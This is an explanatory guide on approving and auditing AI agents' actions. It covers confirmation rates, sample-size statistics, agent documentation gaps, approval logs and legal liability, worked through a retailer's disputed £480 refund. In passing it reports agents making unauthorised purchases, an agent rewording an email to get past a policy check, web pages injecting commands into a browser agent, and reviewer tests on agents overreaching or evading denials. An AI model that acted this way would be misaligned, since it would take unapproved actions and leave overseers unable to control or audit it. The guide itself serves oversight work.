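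Small differences between the rows mean little. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. When it published that figure, it also gave new scores for the two Operator models, 90.8% and 92.1%, both slightly lower than before. GPT-5.5's 98% for high-stakes messages is lower than GPT-5.4's 100%, but OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it tested, so readers can't tell whether the newer model is worse.

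*Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI's launch post, was less precise. OpenAI wrote that the product "requests permission before taking actions of consequence", even though it published the 91.0% figure on the same day. A more accurate sentence would have been "ChatGPT usually asks before it takes an action with consequences, but sometimes it doesn't."

These rates measure how often the agent asks, but a user who is asked can still approve a mistake. Before OpenAI added safeguards, Operator made 13 errors on 100 typical prompts. Users could easily reverse eight of them, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%. If Operator asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about to reach that figure. If they caught only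 59.6%, as participants did in Yan's experiment, confirmations would stop about 55% of all mistakes.

OpenAI's newest figures, for GPT-6 Astra, count unintended outcomes when models do office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra.

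An instruction can therefore make a large difference to one model and a small difference to another. This one didn't eliminate unauthorised transactions for either model. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so the 4.3% rate doesn't estimate how often Astra makes unauthorised purchases in ordinary use and isn't comparable with the confirmation rates in the table.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also write their own confirmation policies. Two products that use the same model may therefore require confirmation at different points, so the retailer can't copy OpenAI's figures into its own record.

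### What 100 trials without a failure show

Even if the retailer runs 100 conversations in which a customer mentions illness and the agent passes every one to an employee, the agent might still fail to do so in up to about 3% of real cases.

If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance that one trial succeeds is 1 − *q*, and the chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, the retailer sets this chance to 5%:

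**(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03**

If the agent failed 3% of the time, about 1 in 20 sets of 100 trials would contain no failures. The retailer can therefore rule out failure rates above 3% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a rate of 1% or 2%.

If the agent completes a set of trials without a failure, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the agent fails once in 100 trials, the upper limit is about 4.7%, compared with 3% for no failures.

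This matters most when a failure is costly. If the £94 refund limit existed only in the agent's instructions, about 24 of the 800 larger refunds would go out unreviewed each month at a 3% failure rate. Setting the limit in the payment system is much easier than running thousands of trials.

The same calculation applies to published results. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent by hand on eight tasks in which it might mistakenly share sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight. With so few trials, the true failure rate on similar tasks could be as high as 31%. The result is encouraging, but a buyer can't conclude from it that the agent never makes this mistake.

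The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and don't all repeat the same case. A hundred trials with the message "I was in hospital" show almost nothing about customers who describe an illness differently. Yue could have run 1,000 trials on her toy inbox without ever triggering the compaction she blames for the deletions.

### Judging an agent by its public documentation

A company choosing an agent often can't run these tests before buying, so it has to start with what the developer publishes. Staufer and colleagues examined this material for 30 widely used agents. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields on topics such as approval requirements, monitoring and safety tests. They used only public information and corrections from developers, who had four weeks to reply. About 23% of the developers responded, and only four sent substantive comments.

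The AI Agent Index is good evidence of what developers had disclosed about their agents as of 31 December 2025, the date its *Further Details* gives for the results. It is not good evidence of whether the agents behaved as described, because the researchers didn't test their behavior.

Approval requirements varied with the type of agent. Three command-line agents required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 agents offered some form of live supervision for critical actions.

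Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others that could act autonomously had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let an administrator stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the retailer used such a platform, it would have to shut down the chat service for every customer to stop one faulty refund conversation.

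Ten agents showed a detailed trace of their actions with visible reasoning, while six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they reached a limit, so an auditor might have no record of what those agents did.

The largest gaps were in safety information. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no testing by outsiders for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields.

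An agent may have a safeguard that the index doesn't list. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. HubSpot, for example, might have a stop control that its public documentation didn't mention. A buyer should ask the developer about each gap in the index and get the answer in writing.

Even a complete entry doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop every dangerous command. Claude Code's documentation was the fullest in the index, but Anthropic's own tests found that auto mode let some through.

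### Three agents compared

Staufer and colleagues describe three products in more detail. Perplexity, a search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses set up agents that work with their customer data. The table shows what the researchers found as of 31 December 2025.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | Goes ahead once the user starts a task | Required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
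| Intervention | The user can interrupt, take over or stop it | The user can't easily step in until it finishes | No documented way to stop it |
| Limits on what it can reach | A separate virtual computer with limited network access from the command line | None found beyond defences against hostile instructions | Tool permissions and user roles, mostly within the company's own systems |
| Published safety tests | A system card with results for the agent | None found for the agent | A security test by an outside company, without methods or results |

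The entry on interrupting ChatGPT Agent comes from OpenAI's launch post.

Comet had the weakest documented controls of the three. In 2025, security researchers also found several ways for a web page to give it commands. Someone using it to compare kettles would have had little published evidence about what it might do on a hostile page.

Breeze is harder to judge from outside because each business decides how its agents start and whether they need approval. HubSpot can document the default, but a customer whose data a Breeze agent changes needs the business's own permission record to find out what that business chose.

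Perplexity and HubSpot may have changed their products since the snapshot, and OpenAI already has. OpenAI has marked its ChatGPT agent launch post as outdated. In July 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Work, which *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as an agent that acts across a user's apps and files and can work for hours. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*, ChatGPT Work also absorbed Atlas, another of the 30 agents in the index.

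OpenAI's older help page, *ChatGPT agent*, is still available. It lists confirmations for high-impact actions, refusals, monitoring and supervision on certain sites, and warns that these don't eliminate all risks. But in the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, users reported that agent mode was gone. One of them found that ChatGPT Work couldn't hand the browser over to the user for a login, which agent mode could do. Someone who applied the 2025 approval figures to ChatGPT Work would be relying on tests of a different product.

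OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams share, raise the same problem as Breeze. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reports that users decide when an agent needs permission, and that sending an email "can require approval". The retailer would have to check each agent's settings to find out whether sending an email does require approval.

### Ten questions for any agent

A deployer can use the following questions to compare an agent's documentation with its behaviour. The answers are for Codex with Auto-review turned on and come from the OpenAI documents and research described earlier. The last column suggests a test for each answer.

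| Question | What OpenAI has published | What the deployer should test |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do without any check? | Read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands inside its sandbox | Can it edit a file just outside those folders? |
| Who or what reviews other actions? | A second AI agent reviews most of them, and the user reviews requests to operate another application | Does each kind of request reach the right reviewer? |
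| What does the reviewer see? | The conversation, the proposed action and relevant tool results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning | Does it notice when a request contradicts a tool result? |
| What enforces the rules? | The sandbox is software, but the reviewer's decision depends on a model's judgement | Does the reviewer reach the same decision when the request has different wording? |
| What happens after a denial? | Codex has to find a materially safer route or ask the user | Does it try to get the same result another way? |
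| What stops the agent? | Codex ends its turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews | How many more actions run after a person tells it to stop? |
| Who can change the settings? | Users can write a local policy, but the company's managed settings take precedence | Can a user loosen a managed setting? |
| What evidence does a review leave? | The reviewer gives a reason for its decision | Does the log show who or what approved each action? |
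| How often does the review fail? | It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached | What share does it deny in at least 100 cases from the deployer's own work? |
| Which version do the results cover? | GPT-6 Astra made no attempt to get around a denial in OpenAI's test | Does the model now in use behave the same way? |

OpenAI's unusually detailed documentation at least partly answers all ten questions. A deployer still has to run the tests, starting with the one for the most damaging failure. If Codex can reach a live customer database, the company should first check that the sandbox blocks changes to it. An occasional bad approval matters much less if Codex works only on a disposable copy.

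The answer to the last question can change quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* (2026) describe another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, becoming available in Codex in autumn 2026. A company that tested Codex with Astra should rerun its tests before it lets employees select Terra, even if nobody has changed any permissions.

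## Using the records to establish who was responsible

A customer tells the retailer's agent that his £480 washing machine never arrived. The retailer refunds him on 10 November. A week later, a routine check of refunds turns up a delivery note with his signature. The courier had sent it to the retailer on 8 November. According to the permission record, an employee should have reviewed a refund of this size. The finance manager needs a log of this refund to find out whether anyone did, and why the money still went out.

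### What the log has to hold

Each entry should follow one action from the request to the result.

| Field | Entry for the washing machine | What nobody could tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | At 10:02 the customer reported that his order hadn't arrived | Whether anyone asked for the refund |
| Action | The agent proposed refunding £480 to the original card. The entry names its model and the version of its instructions | What the agent tried to do, and which version of it |
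| Rule and version | REFUND-2, version 4 | Which rule applied that day |
| Permission mode | Standard, set by the finance manager on 1 October | Whether a setting had changed the rule's effect |
| Reviewer | A named employee, signed in to her own account, with a limit of £500 | Whether a person decided, and whether she had the authority |
| What the reviewer saw | The order, the conversation, past refunds and the delivery note | Whether she could have noticed the mistake |
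| Decision and time | Approved at 11:40 | Whether the approval came before the payment |
| Result | The payment system paid £480 at 11:41, the only payment under this approval | Whether the retailer paid, and how many times |

The last row matters because one approval can lead to several payments. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this can happen when an agent retries a step, hands it to another agent or restarts after a crash, because each attempt gets a new single-use token. To prevent this, the system that issues the tokens has to keep a permanent count of how many times the agent has used each approval.

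AWS also recommends logging the reviewer's reason. An entry such as "No proof of delivery on file" would show the finance manager what the employee believed when she approved the refund. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and recording whether each one acted independently or for a particular user.

### Why a list of tool calls isn't enough

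A list of tool calls for the washing machine might show that the agent looked up an order, refunded £480 and sent a message. It would prove that the agent requested the refund, but wouldn't show whether anyone approved it.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor has to answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. In their example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job properly or found a way around the check.

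A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Testing a rule against a log has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the result is always the third. For example, nobody can check "an employee approves every refund over £94" against a log with no field for the approver, even if it holds a million refunds. The retailer should therefore check that the log has every field needed for each rule in its permission record.

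Software that asks for approval doesn't necessarily keep proof of the approval. *Right to History* (2026) criticises popular toolkits for this. LangGraph, for instance, can pause an agent until a person responds, but the pause leaves no history that an outsider could verify.

Somebody could also alter the log afterwards. Nian and colleagues rank protection against this at four levels:

- *None*: anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
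- *Append-only*: nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- *Hash-chained*: each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing one entry breaks the links after it.
- *Signed*: a digital signature also lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the retailer's own system.

The strongest level needn't slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained entries. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis was better at recording which agent ran an action than at tracing the request back through other agents. A signature also proves only that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, not that the entry was true when written.

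### Working out why the retailer paid

The entry in the first table describes a reviewer's mistake, because she approved the refund even though the delivery note was on her screen. Different entries would have given a different explanation for the same £480.

| Cause | What the log would show | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rule | The employee saw everything the rule required, but the rule didn't require the delivery note | The finance manager, who owns the rule |
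| Failed enforcement | The employee rejected the refund at 11:40, and the payment system paid it at 11:41 | Whoever runs the approval and payment software |
| Reviewer's miss | The delivery note was on the screen, and the employee approved | The employee, and whoever sets her workload |
| Outdated record | The screen showed last month's refund policy, which didn't require proof of delivery, although the current version does | Whoever publishes the policy |
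| Changed setting | Nobody reviewed the refund, because a shift supervisor had turned on the "peak season" setting that morning and typed £500 instead of £150 | The supervisor, and the administrator who let her raise the limit that far |

The most useful field records what the reviewer saw. Without it, a bad rule, a problem the reviewer overlooked and an outdated record would all leave the same entry, "employee approved £480", and the employee would probably be blamed for all three. The permission mode is almost as useful, because without it the supervisor's typing error would look like a fault in the payment system.

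Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, found workflows that failed to enforce a rejection. They took public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating tasks, and ran each one twice with the same content, approving the action once and rejecting it once. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, 55 held the action back after a rejection and four went ahead. Three of those four never checked whether the action had been approved before they sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a social media post. The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so the result doesn't show how common the fault is among n8n workflows in general.

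The fourth workflow is more worrying for anyone who relies on a log, because it followed the right path after a rejection but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. If the retailer's software had this fault, the log would show that the employee had approved a refund she had rejected. The approval software should therefore save her answer when she presses the button, separately from anything the workflow writes later.

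An approval can also become invalid before the agent acts on it. Deng and colleagues tested bank transfers that a person had approved on condition that a minimum balance remained in the account. Another payment then took the balance below that minimum. All four approved transfers still went ahead with each of the three models tested. If the employee approves the £480 only because the customer has had no other refund this month, the log should record that condition and whether the payment system checked it again before paying.

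The causes can also combine. The supervisor's £500 limit is partly a bad rule, because under the retailer's own principle people lower down can tighten a limit but not loosen it. If the log shows two causes, the retailer should fix both.

None of this explains why the agent proposed the refund. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agents' failures into three types. *System factors* come from how developers trained and built the agent, including its standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information available. For example, the courier's website may have been down, so that the agent had only the customer's word. *Cognitive errors* are mistakes in what the agent notices, understands or decides. For example, the agent may have received the delivery note and misread it.

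Investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the system's tools to tell these explanations apart. In this case, the courier's reply to the agent would probably show which one is right. Whichever it is, a better model would fix only the agent's mistake, not the separate failure of the review.

### Dividing duties between companies

Several companies were involved in the washing machine refund. IMDA's framework lists six kinds of participant, and the table applies them to the retailer.

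| Participant | In the retailer's case | What the retailer might need from it after the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the agent's model | Whether the model changed before 10 November |
| Platform provider | The company whose platform runs the agent | Whether its approval step worked |
| Tooling provider | The payment company and the courier | Which requests they received, and how they answered |
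| System provider | Whoever built the agent on that platform | The agent's instructions and the design of the approval screen |
| Deployer | The retailer | The rules, the settings and the reviewers' workload |
| End user | The customer | What he told the agent |

One company can have several of these roles. If the retailer built the agent itself, it is both system provider and deployer, and it can't blame a supplier for a badly designed approval screen.

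IMDA holds that the organisation deploying an agent, and the people who oversee it, remain accountable for what it does. It advises deployers to have clear contracts with outside companies and to ask them for technical features such as logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. The retailer should settle both before anything goes wrong, because a platform that deletes its logs after 30 days won't have the relevant records if a dispute starts in the sixth week.

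Inside the organisation, IMDA suggests that senior managers decide what agents may be used for and set the limits. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Security teams set minimum protections and try to break them. Employees who use the agent follow the policies and report faults. At PwC Singapore, another team advises on risk and controls, and the use case owner is also accountable for ensuring suitable human oversight. That last duty matters for the retailer because it makes a senior person answer for a review process that doesn't work.

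### Terminal 3's payroll agent

Terminal 3, the data-privacy company, settles much of this before its payroll agent starts work. Each month the human resources director issues what the company calls a Verifiable Credential of Intent, a digitally secured statement of what the agent may do in that month's run. It sets the government contribution rates that apply, as well as the payment ceiling and the limits on records and expense claims mentioned earlier.

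According to IMDA, Terminal 3 records each step of the run in a log designed to be tamper-proof. The log includes the actions that the secure hardware blocks, whether they result from the agent's own error or from someone else's hostile instructions.

Records of blocked actions are useful evidence. If the agent tried to exceed the ceiling three times and then paid an amount just below it, a payment history would show only one normal transfer, while the full log would also show the three blocked attempts before it.

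The credential also shows who authorised what, so the director can't later claim that she expected a lower ceiling. But she authorises the terms of the run, not each payment. If the agent overpays one employee by £300 and the total stays within the safety margin she allowed, the hardware may let it through. The log would then prove that the agent stayed within its authority, and investigators would have to examine the size of the margin or the salary data. IMDA doesn't report how often the controls have stopped an error.

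Other organisations want credentials that work between companies. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that manages a global system of identifiers for legal entities, proposes Agent Mandate Credentials, which an agent could use to prove whom it acts for and what authority it has. If the courier's agent had one, the retailer could check the authority behind a booking before accepting a charge.

### Whether naming an approver helps

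The retailer's log names the employee who approved the £480. Being named may make her more careful, and it lets her manager ask what she saw and why she believed the customer. If the log recorded only "admin", the investigation would stop there. But a name also gives the retailer someone convenient to blame.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure even though she had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish compares her to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

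Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* reported that human error was mainly to blame. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout, so they misjudged it. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a pipe that clogged again on the day of the accident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that the focus on them hid the decisions of the people who had designed the controls and run the plant.

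The retailer can test for the same problem by asking whether another competent employee, with the same screen and workload, would have stopped the refund. Suppose the employee had 180 refunds to review on 10 November because her colleague was ill. At five minutes each, they would take 15 hours, but she had a working day of seven and a half hours, which left two and a half minutes for each. Her manager knew or could have known this, and the employee couldn't change it.

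Employees can be expected to miss some wrong refunds even when they are working as well as usual. In the September test, they stopped 30 of 50. If about 16 of the 800 refunds they review each month are wrong, roughly six will get through. Disciplining an employee for one of those six would punish her for an error rate that the retailer had measured and accepted when it chose to rely on its employees' reviews. It would be different if she had approved 50 refunds in a row on a quiet afternoon without opening an order.

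Naming an employee as the approver improves accountability only if she has the authority to refuse, enough time to look and the information that would reveal a mistake. To show whether she had all three, the log should record her approval limit, the length of her queue that day and what was on her screen. It should also name the people who set these conditions. If the entry for the £480 links to the finance manager's rule and the team leader's staffing plan, an investigator can look at their decisions as well as the employee's.

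### What courts and legislators have decided

The employee's responsibility to her employer is separate from the retailer's responsibility to its customers. A company can't avoid responsibility to its customers by blaming its software, at least according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could book at once and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's page on bereavement travel ruled out applications after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference between the fares. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal that heard his claim called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was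 part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada also argued that he could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. The tribunal said the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. IMDA suggests that deployers ask users to double-check what an agent tells them. Such a notice may help users, but given this ruling, it may not protect a company whose agent was wrong.

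Records affected the result too. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it didn't produce, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal inferred that such evidence wouldn't have helped its case. If a customer sues the retailer over a refused refund and the retailer can't produce the log, a court might reason the same way.

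The decision concerns a chatbot's answer rather than an agent's action, and a small-claims ruling from one Canadian province doesn't bind courts in the UK or the EU. But the tribunal's reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that pays money or cancels an order itself.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code as *section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature gives the example of a system that misdiagnoses a patient, where the defendant might otherwise argue that the system's independence absolved everyone.

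The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. If a customer in California sued the retailer over an agent's mistake, the retailer couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. It could try to show that the payment company's software had ignored an employee's rejection, but it would need the log to do so.

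### The cost of keeping the log

Storing these entries costs little. At five kilobytes each, the entries for 10,000 refunds a month take up about 600 megabytes a year. A complete technical trace, with every call to the model and every reply from a tool, is far larger, and IMDA warns that organisations struggle to extract anything useful from that much data.

Agno therefore recommends keeping the log of approvals for as long as the product exists, but describes 30 to 120 days as typical for traces, which developers use to find faults. This works for most of the retailer's refunds, but the courier's reply to the agent would be in the trace. If the customer's claim comes to light after five months, the finance manager could still find out who approved the refund but not what the agent had read. The retailer should copy the relevant part of the trace into permanent storage as soon as anyone disputes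 a refund.

Privacy is the more serious drawback. To show what the employee saw, the log has to hold the customer's name, address and messages, which sometimes mention an illness. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning and browsing history can also be sensitive, although investigators may need both. A record of every document a reviewer opened, and when, also puts her work under close surveillance. She should know that the log exists, and the retailer should limit who can read it and for what purpose.

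IMDA advises organisations to prevent anyone from deleting the evidence of an agent's failures, but data protection law requires the retailer to delete personal data it no longer needs. The retailer can reduce this conflict by splitting each entry. The permanent part holds the refund's reference number, amount, rule, mode, reviewer, decision and times, along with a digital fingerprint of what the reviewer saw. The retailer keeps the conversation and documents in a separate store with tighter access, and deletes them when the period for legal claims ends. While the documents exist, the fingerprint can prove that nobody has altered them. After they are deleted, the log will still show that an employee approved £480 under version 4 of the rule, but it will no longer be possible to check whether the delivery note was on her screen.
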